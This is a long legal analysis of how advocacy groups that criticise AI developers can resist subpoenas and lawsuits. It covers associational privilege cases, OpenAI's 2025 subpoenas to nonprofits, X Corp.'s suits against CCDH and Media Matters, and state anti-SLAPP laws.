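Advocacy groups have a further protection that ordinary businesses usually lack. Associational privilege, under the First Amendment, protects them from being forced to disclose their members, donors or internal communications. It comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), which the Supreme Court recounted at length in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). Alabama's attorney general was trying to ban the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from the state, and demanded the names and addresses of all its members there. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000, more than $1 million in today's money. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, reasoning that disclosure would lead members to leave and deter others from joining, and that the state had no interest strong enough to justify this.

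The court extended the same reasoning to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had demanded the name and address of everyone who gave more than $5,000 in a year to either of two conservative charities, and had threatened the charities with fines and the loss of their tax-exempt status. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but the court held that disclosure to the state alone could still deter donors, and that California had not tailored its demand closely enough to its purposes.

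Both cases involved state officials, whereas OpenAI is a private company and not bound by the First Amendment. But OpenAI can force people to hand over documents only through a court, and courts must follow the First Amendment. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (Fisher, 2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that the privilege applies even when everyone in the lawsuit is private.

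*Perry* arose from Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that limited marriage in California to a man and a woman. Two same-sex couples sued to overturn it and asked its official sponsors for every communication with any third party that mentioned the measure. Both sides took this to include internal discussions of strategy. The trial judge thought the privilege protected, at most, the identities of rank-and-file volunteers, and ordered the sponsors to hand over 21 documents from a sample of 60. The Ninth Circuit overruled him and set out a two-step test.

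The group claiming the privilege must first offer some evidence that disclosure would lead to harassment, drive away members, discourage new ones or otherwise chill the group's activity. This is not a high bar. One member of the Proposition 8 campaign's executive committee swore that disclosure would "drastically alter" how he communicated in future. Fisher thought the evidence lacked detail but accepted it.

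The sender then has to show that the information is highly relevant to the case, that the request is carefully tailored to avoid unnecessary interference with protected activity, and that the information is not available elsewhere. The judge weighs that need against the harm. "Highly relevant" is a stricter standard than Rule 26's. In *Perry*, Fisher agreed that the couples' request met the Rule 26 standard but ruled against them under the stricter one, partly because they could get much of what they needed from messages the campaign had sent to voters.

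Fisher limited the privilege to private communications among the core group who worked out the campaign's strategy and messages, so it doesn't cover a letter urging supporters to get out and work for the measure. A protective order, which restricts who may see the documents, can reduce the harm and so weaken the group's claim, though Fisher thought it could not eliminate the harm. Under the ruling, a narrow request for crucial internal messages might still succeed.

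A second dispute in the same case showed how these limits work for groups outside a lawsuit. The sponsors of Proposition 8 subpoenaed organisations that had campaigned against it, and the trial court ordered some of them to produce documents. In its second *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* ruling (2010), the Ninth Circuit said the privilege could cover a core group drawn from several organisations, which helps coalitions. But it declined to overturn the order, partly because the groups had not given the trial court enough information to identify that core group. It also held that a nonparty ordinarily can't appeal such an order until it has disobeyed the order and been held in contempt. The ACLU of Northern California, one of the campaigners, called the ruling an important victory and then turned over documents so that the case could move forward.

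To benefit from the privilege, a watchdog therefore needs sworn statements about the likely harm, a clear account of who shaped its strategy, and some kind of list of what it is withholding. Its location also matters, because courts near the recipient usually decide disputes over a subpoena. *Perry* binds federal courts in California, but Johnston lived in Oklahoma. The federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma had already recognised the privilege between private litigants in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987), one of the cases Fisher relied on, so the result there would probably have been similar.

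### Chevron's subpoena to Amazon Watch

The closest precedent for OpenAI's subpoenas comes from the federal district where Musk sued OpenAI. A court in Ecuador had ordered Chevron to pay $19 billion for polluting the rainforest. In a separate New York lawsuit, Chevron accused Ecuadorian residents, their lawyers and their advisers of obtaining that judgment by fraud. It alleged they had bribed judges, ghostwritten expert reports and run a pressure campaign in the United States. Amazon Watch, a California nonprofit that had criticised Chevron for years, was not a party to the case, but Chevron said the defendants were using it as a mouthpiece.

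Chevron demanded all of Amazon Watch's documents about any protest, petition or social media activity concerning the company, and about six named campaigns. It also asked for documents about managing "related websites", which it defined to include more than sixty addresses, one of them an Amnesty International site. It wanted to question the group's executive director about contacts with journalists, filmmakers, investors and other nonprofits.

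Amazon Watch answered with sworn statements from its staff. One manager said that communities in the Amazon would stop sharing information if they thought it might reach Chevron or the Ecuadorian government. Another reported being followed, photographed and videotaped, and feared worse if the group's strategy became known. At the hearing Cousins said, "I must err on the side of protecting the First Amendment activity," according to Fox Business' *Judge rejects Chevron subpoena of advocacy group in Ecuador case*.

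Cousins applied the *Perry* test and quashed the demands for documents and testimony, calling the document requests "egregiously overbroad". The judge in New York had found probable cause to believe that the defendants had committed five specific acts of fraud, none of which involved Amazon Watch or the pressure campaign. Chevron complained that the defendants were withholding documents, but Cousins replied that Chevron was asking Amazon Watch for different ones.

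The most important part of the ruling for AI watchdogs is its rejection of the mouthpiece theory. Cousins wrote that even if Amazon Watch had been speaking for the defendants, nothing suggested that it had done more than advocate a cause, which the First Amendment protects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2013) repeated that conclusion in a later order in the same dispute. A company can't strip a critic of the privilege merely by showing that the critic is helping the company's opponent.

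Cousins still gave Chevron two weeks to send narrower subpoenas tied to facts it had already established with reasonable certainty. He did not penalize Chevron, because it had discussed the objections with Amazon Watch and taken some steps to meet them, but he warned that he would if it sent another demand as broad. Chevron also subpoenaed Google and Yahoo for the identities and login records behind more than 100 email accounts. Lawyers for the owners of 37 accounts challenged this, and Cousins later quashed the subpoenas for all but seven of them, according to Amazon Watch.

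OpenAI could argue that evidence about who was behind a public campaign might have been more central to its case than to Chevron's, because its counterclaims accused Musk of running such a campaign against it. This is a fair distinction, and a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other judges. But a nonprofit's criticism of OpenAI would help prove those counterclaims only if Musk had something to do with it, so the argument supports questions about Musk much more than questions about other subjects.

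### What the 2026 Supreme Court ruling changes

*First Choice* concerned a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state's attorney general, who had publicly accused such groups of misleading people, subpoenaed 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. No member of the public had complained about the group. The nonprofit sued in federal court, but the lower courts said it had suffered no injury yet because no state court had ordered it to produce anything.

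On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private donor information discourages donors as soon as an official makes it and for as long as it is outstanding. The Court reached this conclusion even though the attorney general would need a court's help to enforce the subpoena, the group could still raise money anonymously through one web page, and a court might order the state to keep the names secret.

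The court decided only whether the group could sue, not whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that recipients of government subpoenas now have more leverage to narrow them and stronger grounds for going straight to federal court.

A nonprofit that gets a subpoena from a company gains much less. First Choice sued under a civil rights statute that covers people who act under state authority, which a company's lawyers in a private lawsuit normally do not. A nonprofit facing a federal subpoena like OpenAI's could already object or ask a federal court to quash it. The justices' reasoning may still help a watchdog show, at the first step of the *Perry* test, that a demand for donor names would chill its work, because all nine thought such harm inevitable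 when a state official makes the demand. A judge might find a company less frightening than an attorney general, who can bring charges, but a donor who works in the AI industry might fear the company at least as much.

The ruling came too late to affect the 2025 subpoenas. AI watchdogs could use it most directly in a different situation, if a state official sympathetic to a developer demanded a critic's donor list.

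### Four kinds of request

OpenAI's subpoenas asked about several quite different things, and a judge would probably have treated them differently.

Questions about Musk's money are the easiest to defend. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment, and secret payments to its critics would have been evidence of it. The request to Encode covered gifts, loans and investments made "directly or indirectly" by Musk or entities affiliated with him. Even thezvi, whose commentary on the subpoenas is scathing, called this request "relatively well-scoped" in what he described as an amateur legal analysis. It threatens the privacy of at most one donor, Musk, who was already a party to the lawsuit. A group that has never received money from him can answer it in a sentence.

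OpenAI could also have asked Musk, and under *Perry* it would have had to explain why that was not enough. It had a decent answer, because someone who funds critics in secret has an obvious reason not to produce the records. Its position was weaker on whether it had real grounds for suspicion, which Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann doubted. A judge might have agreed with him and still allowed the question because it was so easy to answer.

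A demand for the name of every donor is much harder to justify. OpenAI drafted this one with some care, asking for documents "sufficient to show" who had given, how much and when, so Encode would not have had to produce every email about fundraising. There is also an argument for asking, since money can pass through intermediaries whose names the recipient would not recognize. But the request about Musk already covered indirect contributions. The full list would mostly have exposed people with no connection to the lawsuit, a kind of disclosure the Supreme Court has worried about since 1958. OpenAI might have persuaded a judge to allow a narrower request, such as one for large gifts made since Musk sued, with only the outside lawyers permitted to see the names.

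The request for all of Encode's communications about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency, had no obvious bearing on Musk's claims or OpenAI's counterclaims unless Musk was directing Encode's lobbying. Another request already covered any involvement by Musk in Encode's "activities, advocacy, lobbying, public statements, or policy positions" concerning OpenAI.

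The potential harm was also unusually clear. In *Perry*, Fisher cited an earlier case that protected trade associations' internal discussions of legislation, partly because their opponents in the lawsuit could have used them to gain an unfair political advantage. OpenAI and Encode were lobbying over the same bill. The privilege would not have covered everything in Encode's files. *Perry* does not protect mass emails or appeals to supporters, and it might not protect messages to legislators. But OpenAI would first have had to show that those messages were relevant to Musk's case, which would have been difficult.

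The broad demand for documents about OpenAI's governance and structure covered The Midas Project's conversations with former employees. Some could have been relevant, because former employees may have known what the founders promised and whether they kept those promises. But OpenAI had its own records and knew who had worked for it, so it had better ways to find out. What former employees told The Midas Project in confidence would do little to show whether Musk was harassing the company.

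The privilege fits these conversations less neatly than it fits a donor list, because a former employee who talks to a watchdog may be neither a member nor a strategist. But Fisher said that the first step of the test depends on whether disclosure would deter protected activity, whatever the type of information. Cousins gave weight to similar evidence when Amazon Watch said that communities would stop talking to it. The harm would also fall largely on people outside the lawsuit. A donor whose name leaks may stop giving, but a source whose name reaches a former employer may face legal trouble or lose work, and other potential sources will notice. The request about SB 53 probably had the weakest legal basis, but disclosing these conversations could have done more lasting damage to outside scrutiny.

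### The argument that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics

Calvin and Johnston both suspected that the lawsuit with Musk was a pretext. They and others who agree with them make four claims: OpenAI demanded much more than it needed, it had less burdensome ways to ask, the subpoenas arrived during policy fights, and the company could foresee the burden on small groups. From these they infer that OpenAI wanted to frighten its critics or wear them down.

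The strongest claim is that OpenAI asked for too much. It had asked about Musk, Meta and the takeover bid, and it is hard to see why it also needed information about SB 53 for the lawsuit. Kwon replied that lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That is a fair description of how litigation works, because a lawyer who asks too narrowly may miss something and not get a second chance. In *Perry*, two same-sex couples asked their opponents for every communication that mentioned Proposition 8. The court found the request too broad, but no one concluded that the couples were trying to intimidate a statewide political campaign.

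But this reply depends on the two sides negotiating. Kwon said that the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges, but neither his account nor Calvin's mentions an offer by OpenAI to drop the request about SB 53 or limit it to Musk. Such an offer would have been good evidence that the broad wording was only an opening position. Cousins spared Chevron a penalty partly because it had made some effort of this kind. Asking broadly also works best between two large companies with lawyers on retainer. A founder with no lawyer may not know that a request for "all" of something can be negotiated.

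OpenAI had less burdensome ways to find out about Musk, such as a letter or a subpoena with one or two questions. Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up The Midas Project's tax filing, which showed that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," Johnston said. The filing should have made a secret campaign by the world's richest man look less likely, though it would not have settled the matter, since even a small total can come from one embarrassing donor.

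The best defence of OpenAI's subpoena is that a litigant may investigate a rival's hidden allies and doesn't have to take their word for it. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the bid, and if the people closest to Musk would not produce documents, as OpenAI complained, it was reasonable to look elsewhere. This explains why OpenAI might prefer a subpoena to a polite letter, but not the subpoena's length. Chevron made a similar argument about uncooperative defendants, which failed because the missing documents were not the ones it was demanding from Amazon Watch.

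The timing is weaker evidence of harassment than it seems, because the approaching end of discovery would have produced much the same dates. Advocacy groups are also nearly always campaigning, so almost any subpoena to one will arrive during a campaign. The coincidence is more suspicious in Encode's case because OpenAI requested its emails about the bill, SB 53. The court schedule can explain why OpenAI acted in August, but not why it requested those emails.

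OpenAI's lawyers almost certainly foresaw the burden. Grimmelmann told Field that the requests would require "really extensive searches" and detailed answers, and that a motion to quash would cost as much as complying. He expected the requests to have a chilling effect because they would give so much information to such a powerful company, and compared them to Musk's ruinous lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

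Kwon's defence was that subpoenas are routine and "don't assign fault or carry penalties." The claim about penalties is misleading, since a court can hold a recipient in contempt for ignoring a subpoena. A better reply to Grimmelmann is that the rules already let small groups object in writing, which is cheaper than either option he described. Encode did this with free legal help, and OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably have expected other recipients to do the same. Even so, someone had to draft the objection, and Rule 45 required the lawyers to consider the burden before they sent the subpoenas, regardless of any protections the recipients might use later.

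Together, the four claims make a strong case that anyone who sends a three-person group a demand for its donor information, lobbying files and confidential conversations should expect to take up its time, worry its staff and make some of its sources more careful. They also support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI or its lawyers either wanted more information than the lawsuit required or did not care how much they asked for.

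The case that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics is weaker, because other explanations fit the same facts. The lawyers may have reused broad language without much thought. OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely believed that a rival was secretly coordinating their critics, and so wanted to see everything. Or the company may have wanted to learn its opponents' plans, as Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation suspected. Bell's explanation seems to fit the request about SB 53 at least as well as intimidation does, since a company that only wanted to scare Encode didn't need to ask about a topic where the answers would be so useful. Using a lawsuit to gather political intelligence would still be an abuse, though a different one from intimidation.

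OpenAI's internal messages about the subpoenas and evidence of how it chose the recipients could help settle the question. The political explanation would become more likely if OpenAI considered, but left out, groups that had supported Musk in court but had no role in policy. If the list instead came from a lawyer's search for anyone who had signed an open letter or filed a brief, carelessness would become a more likely explanation.

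A judge could have protected the nonprofits, including by blocking the request to Encode about SB 53, without proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to frighten them. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, the Supreme Court recognised that government action can restrict freedom of association even when nobody intends it to. Under the *Perry* test, courts likewise consider how disclosure would affect the group.

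## Lawsuits that punish criticism

A subpoena can take up a watchdog's time and intrude on its privacy, but a lawsuit can also bankrupt it. A group that receives a nonparty subpoena can object and wait, as Encode did. A defendant has to answer the claims, usually through a lawyer, and may have to pay damages. Companies sometimes have good reason to sue their critics, but even a suit that the company will probably lose can seriously harm the critic.

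### What makes a lawsuit a SLAPP

A SLAPP, a name that dates from 1988, is a suit over public speech that serves to silence a critic through its cost more than its merit. Gurakar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further and says the goal of such a suit is to hurt the speaker, not to win. One way to identify such a suit is to ask whether the plaintiff would still sue if the critic could defend the case for free. A plaintiff who wants a correction or compensation would still have a reason to sue, but one who mainly wants the critic to run out of money would not.

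A suit can therefore be weak, or silence someone, without being a SLAPP. A restaurant owner who sincerely believes that a reviewer invented a case of food poisoning may sue and fail to prove it, having wanted only a retraction. If a charity publishes a memo it knows to be forged, and the company it smeared wins a defamation case, the charity may have to close, but the company has used the courts for their proper purpose.

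Cost matters so much because each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. A nonprofit with an annual budget of $300,000 couldn't afford a $400,000 defense, even if its lawyers were certain it would win. For the company suing it, the same amount would be a minor expense. If the company then offered to drop the case if the nonprofit deleted a report, the nonprofit's directors would have a strong reason to agree, even if the report was accurate. Other critics who heard about the case might decide not to publish at all.

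Lawsuits can punish critics even where the law protects them. California has some of the country's strongest protections against SLAPPs, but a years-long libel suit nearly bankrupted the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, the center's general counsel told Columbia Journalism Review (*The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought*, 2025). In Wisconsin, which has no such protections, a suit almost bankrupted a small newspaper that had reported a businessman's use of an anti-gay slur at a county meeting.

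### Counting SLAPPs

Until recently, nobody in the United States had tried to count these suits systematically. In November 2025, First Amendment Watch, a free speech group at New York University, launched a database called the SLAPP Back Initiative. Its researchers look for cases in which a judge cites an anti-SLAPP law. They found 500 for 2024. The defendants included activists, politicians, whistleblowers and customers who had left bad reviews online.

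Sixty-nine of the cases involved the media, which the researchers define to include documentary makers and social media influencers. Judges fully or partly dismissed 46 of those, about two-thirds. The dismissal rate for all 500 cases was 49%.

The method misses many cases, because twelve states have no anti-SLAPP law for a judge to cite and a critic who deletes a report as soon as a lawyer's letter arrives never appears in a court ruling. It also counts suits that may not be SLAPPs, since a judge can cite the law while refusing to apply it. The 500 figure is best read as the number of cases in which an anti-SLAPP law came up. Jared Schroeder, a journalism professor who studies SLAPPs, told Columbia Journalism Review that the data support the long-standing argument that most of these suits are frivolous. That seems too strong, because a suit can fail without being frivolous and about half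 of the cases had not been dismissed.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Two lawsuits by X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, show how hard it can be to classify a case. Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022 and let thousands of banned users return. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes research on hate speech and misinformation, responded in February 2023 with a report called "Toxic Twitter", which estimated that ten of the returning accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X sued the CCDH in July 2023 and asked for at least "tens of millions of dollars".

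According to the ruling in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), X said that CCDH had improperly obtained data in two ways. For its report "Toxic Twitter", CCDH had used an automated tool to scrape 9,615 posts by the ten accounts. X's terms of service prohibited scraping, and the report openly described it. CCDH had also used Brandwatch, a company that analysed X's data under a contract with X. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, which was, had shared its login. X also accused CCDH of picking unrepresentative posts to scare off advertisers, and said that at least eight advertisers had immediately paused their spending.

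X sued for breach of its terms of service, violation of a federal anti-hacking law, and interference with its contract with Brandwatch. It did not sue for defamation, the usual claim over a false report that damages someone's reputation. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. CCDH argued that X could not prove this and that X did not want CCDH's lawyers investigating how much hate speech was on the platform. When Breyer asked X's lawyer about the missing defamation claim, the lawyer said "we simply did not bring it." A contract claim does not require proof that the report was false, because a researcher can break a website's rules and still publish something true.

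Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024, mainly because of the damages X sought. X conceded that it had not claimed any loss from CCDH's scraping alone. The millions of dollars it sought were all for advertisers' reactions to what CCDH wrote. Breyer held that the First Amendment bars a company from collecting damages for harm to its reputation by suing for breach of contract without proving what defamation requires.

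He contrasted this with a case in which anti-abortion activists had infiltrated Planned Parenthood's conferences and secretly recorded its staff. Planned Parenthood could recover what it had spent on security, because it would probably have needed to protect its staff and events even if the activists had never released the videos. Critics can therefore still be liable for direct damage they do while gathering information.

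The court also rejected X's other arguments. Contract law covers only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the agreement, and CCDH had joined Twitter in 2019, long before anyone could have expected Musk to buy it and bring back banned users. The hacking law covers technological harm, but CCDH had not corrupted or deleted anything, and according to the complaint, the data was on Brandwatch's servers, not X's. Any failure by Brandwatch to secure the data came before CCDH logged in, so CCDH had not caused it.

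Breyer struck the contract and interference claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a judge throw out a claim over speech on a public issue unless the plaintiff shows that it will probably win. X asked to add to its complaint the cost of investigating the scraping and preventing more of it. Its lawyer estimated that prevention would cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps over a hundred thousand. Breyer refused the request, writing that CCDH had collected only posts that anyone could read and that X might simply want to make CCDH spend more on its defence.

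Breyer also ruled on X's motive. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote, adding that X had perhaps also hoped to deter other critics. He inferred this from X's complaint and its lawyers' arguments, without seeing any internal messages. The inference is still strong, because X avoided accusing CCDH of defamation and demanded perhaps hundreds of times what its lawyer said it had spent on stopping scrapers.

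But Breyer did not accept everything CCDH argued. He wrote that the law does not stop big companies from suing small nonprofits if the suit is otherwise sound. He also did not decide whether CCDH had broken X's terms of service, and X may well be right that it did.

X had also sued CCDH's unnamed "supporters and funders", whom it planned to identify later, and quoted a senator who had called CCDH a "foreign dark money group". Breyer found these allegations too vague to proceed. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyers had similar suspicions about who was paying its critics, but they could investigate through subpoenas without accusing the nonprofits of breaking any law.

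The suit may have affected researchers who had nothing to do with CCDH. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that Reuters reported in November 2023. Respondents described more than 100 cancelled, delayed or redirected studies of X, and over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X. X's restructuring under Musk had also made research harder, so fear of being sued probably explains only some of these disruptions.

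X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned unlawful access to data and that CCDH was an activist group trying to damage X's business, not a news organisation, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. One judge questioned X's contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. CCDH won at the earliest possible stage, under one of the country's strongest anti-SLAPP laws, but more than three years after X sued, it still can't be sure that the case is over.

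### X Corp. v. Media Matters

X's suit against Media Matters for America, a progressive media watchdog in Washington, DC, is harder to judge. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X had shown ads for companies such as Apple, IBM and Disney next to neo-Nazi and other hateful content. Many advertisers left. Musk threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued the group and two of its staff members in Texas that month.

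X claimed business disparagement and interference with its relationships with advertisers, according to Law & Crime's *'Sufficient allegations'*. Business disparagement is similar to defamation and concerns false statements that damage a business, so this time X did challenge the accuracy of the criticism.

X's complaint, quoted in Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, alleges that Media Matters set up an unrepresentative feed and kept scrolling and refreshing it until major brands' ads appeared beside offensive posts. X said this produced 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an average user would see. X therefore accepted that the ads had appeared beside those posts, but argued that Media Matters had manufactured the result and given readers a false impression of the platform.

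This is a reasonable criticism of the report, and a company could sue in good faith if it believed the criticism. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, nevertheless called the suit a "classic example of a SLAPP" and said that X could have made its case to the public instead. Musk's threat supports that view, and Breyer cited both the threat and the Media Matters suit as further evidence that X wanted to punish its critics. But no court has yet decided whether the report was misleading, so the argument that the suit was a SLAPP depends more on Musk's words and X's conduct in the litigation than on the weakness of X's claims.

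X's choice of court was contentious. Neither X nor Media Matters had its headquarters in Texas, and X's lawyers said they had filed there because X had users in the state, according to OPB's *New records show Texas judge on X case didn’t sell his Tesla* (2024). That reasoning would justify a suit almost anywhere. Judge Reed O'Connor kept the case on the narrower ground that Media Matters had "targeted" two Texas-based advertisers, Oracle and AT&T, by mentioning them in articles and interviews, The Verge reported. FIRE thought the district had no substantial connection to the dispute and saw the case as a reason to pass a federal anti-SLAPP law, which would apply wherever a company sued.

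O'Connor also owned shares in Tesla, Musk's car company. Media Matters tried to have X disclose Tesla as a company with an interest in the case, which might have forced O'Connor to step aside. He denied the request, calling it an attempt to "force a backdoor recusal", and ordered Media Matters to pay X's legal fees for that dispute.

In August 2024 O'Connor declined to dismiss the suit. A judge at that stage decides only whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations were true, so he did not find that Media Matters had published anything false. But the decision exposed Media Matters to discovery and the cost of preparing for trial. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that Musk had in effect already won, whatever happened later.

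Discovery then went on for well over a year. Media Matters wanted to know what part Musk had played in moderating content, and X resisted having him testify, calling him "one of the busiest men on the planet", according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. X wanted the names of Media Matters' employees, and in April 2026 a Texas federal judge ordered the group to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). A watchdog that is only a witness has a good chance of keeping such material private, as Amazon Watch did against Chevron, but a company that has sued a watchdog over its reporting can much more easily argue that the way the reporting was produced is relevant.

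Media Matters also tried to move the case to California. O'Connor refused in May 2025, but two months later an appeals court told the trial court to reconsider because it had not analysed the request properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). X was also suing in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked those cases, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) called the decision a major blow.

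By then Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X. The Verge reported as early as August 2024 that the litigation had led to layoffs. The Texas attorney general also opened an investigation into the group's reporting in 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission later began its own, which led to litigation that the two sides settled in 2026, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit “Media Matters for America”* (2026). Some of the financial damage may therefore have come from government officials. But the early layoffs came before the federal investigation, so X's suit is a more likely cause of them.

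Judge Breyer ended the CCDH case in eight months, whereas Media Matters was still fighting over documents in Texas after 29 months. The choice of court and the claims probably each explain part of the difference. X told the Texas court that Media Matters had misled people, an accusation it had carefully avoided making against CCDH.

### Could an AI developer do the same?

Both X cases are about posts on a social network, not an AI model. When X filed them, it was a separate company from xAI, Musk's AI developer. xAI bought X in March 2025, and since then X has pursued both cases as part of a frontier developer's corporate group. AI watchdogs who criticise xAI have some reason to worry about how X treats its critics, but the suits are not evidence that AI developers sue people for criticising their models.

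In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users over sexual abuse images made with its Grok model. Masnick and Bode, who write for Techdirt, pointed out that other people were suing xAI over the same problem. The company's suit concerned how someone had used Grok, not what a watchdog had said about it.

Still, an AI developer could easily adapt the contract claim that X used against CCDH. Anyone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account must accept the developer's terms of service. A researcher who sends thousands of automated prompts, or tries to get around the model's safeguards, may well break those terms. The developer could then sue without disputing anything the researcher published. Under Breyer's reasoning, it could not recover revenue lost when customers left after reading the findings, unless it also proved defamation. It could recover foreseeable costs caused by the testing itself,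 which would usually be small.

The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, and several civil liberties groups want the courts to go further. They argue that public policy bars courts from enforcing terms of service to shut down public-interest research. Breyer did not need to decide this, and the Ninth Circuit could also rule for CCDH on damages alone. Researchers would then know that X's theory could not support a ruinous award, but not whether they could safely ignore a ban on automated testing. A published Ninth Circuit ruling would bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

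## Anti-SLAPP laws and the cases they do not reach

An anti-SLAPP law lets someone sued over public speech seek an early dismissal and usually recover their legal fees. Most US states have one, and California's helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate get X's lawsuit dismissed in eight months. But these laws are weaker in federal court, where a large company can often choose to sue, and they offer almost no protection against subpoenas like the ones OpenAI sent to nonprofits.

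### California's law, step by step

Many states' anti-SLAPP laws work much like California's. California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16* gives a defendant 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike, which asks the judge to throw out a claim.

The defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected activity. Protected activity includes statements to a legislature, court or other official body, statements about an issue before such a body, public statements on matters of public interest, and other conduct that furthers free speech or the right to petition the government. Most of what AI watchdogs publish would qualify easily, as would a nonprofit's testimony about a bill like SB 53. Research can qualify too. Breyer struck X's contract claim even though it was formally about how the center had collected posts.

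The plaintiff then has to show a probability of winning. The judge reads sworn statements from both sides as well as the complaint, so a developer that calls a report false must produce some evidence that it is. The standard is lower than "probability" suggests, because California's Supreme Court held in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that a claim survives if it has even minimal merit. If the claim survives, neither side can use the judge's ruling as evidence later in the case.

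Filing an anti-SLAPP motion halts discovery until the judge rules, unless the judge finds good cause to allow some of it. The court is supposed to hold a hearing within 30 days if its schedule permits. For a small group, the pause in discovery may matter as much as the dismissal because it delays the costs.

A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to recover legal fees from the plaintiff. This fee-shifting is deliberately one-sided. A plaintiff who defeats the motion gets fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant solely to cause delay. The rule also helps defendants find a lawyer, since a lawyer who is confident of winning can represent a charity with no money and recover the fees from the company that sued it.

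In state court, either side can appeal the ruling immediately, so a watchdog that loses the motion can ask a higher court to end the case before it has to pay for a trial.

### How protection varies by state

South Dakota became the 40th state with an anti-SLAPP law in March 2026, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model*. The Wyoming Legislature (2026) counted 39 as of April, including South Dakota. The totals probably differ because one source counts a very weak law that the other does not. Until July 2026, for example, Missouri's law applied only to speech and conduct at public hearings, so it would not have protected someone who published a report online. The Institute for Free Speech (2025), which grades every state's law, gave some states a D.

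Some anti-SLAPP laws are weak in less obvious ways. Virginia gives speakers immunity from certain claims but no special procedure for invoking it early in a case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest Developments*. Until 2019, Texas's law covered any lawsuit "related to" someone's speech, but now the suit must be based on the speech or respond to it. Texas also exempted some trade secret claims by employers against their workers from the law, which could matter to a former employee who talks to a watchdog.

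Seventeen states have adopted versions of the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to copy. Michigan had no anti-SLAPP law until its version took effect in March 2026. It covers lawsuits over speech, press, assembly, petition or association "on a matter of public concern", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Michigan*. Like California's law, it lets defendants seek quick dismissal and legal fees, as the law firm Benesch explains in *Michigan's Long-Awaited Anti-SLAPP Law* (2026).

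The uniform act differs from California's law in two main ways. A motion under the act pauses the whole case between the two sides, not just discovery. The judge then requires the plaintiff to offer enough evidence to support each part of the claim, and otherwise applies the ordinary tests for dismissal and summary judgment, rather than estimating who will probably win. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.

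The drafters were cautious because courts had struck down the original anti-SLAPP laws in Washington and Minnesota on constitutional grounds. Washington's supreme court ruled in 2015 that the state's law violated the right to a jury trial because it let judges settle disputed facts in cases that were not frivolous. Both states have since adopted the uniform act, which mostly changes how early a plaintiff must produce evidence and leaves real factual disputes to a jury.

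### Why the protection weakens in federal court

A company can bring a state-law claim such as defamation in federal court if it and the critic are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The court then applies state law to the substance of the dispute and federal law to the procedure. Judges disagree about whether anti-SLAPP laws are substantive or procedural, and they have increasingly ruled against defendants who invoke these laws.

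Federal appeals courts in much of the country have refused to allow certain states' anti-SLAPP motions, mainly because federal rules already determine when a judge can end a case before trial. On a motion to dismiss under Rule 12, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, whereas an anti-SLAPP motion requires the plaintiff to support them with evidence. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled in 2019 that the two approaches conflict, so Media Matters could not use Texas's anti-SLAPP law when X sued it in federal court there.

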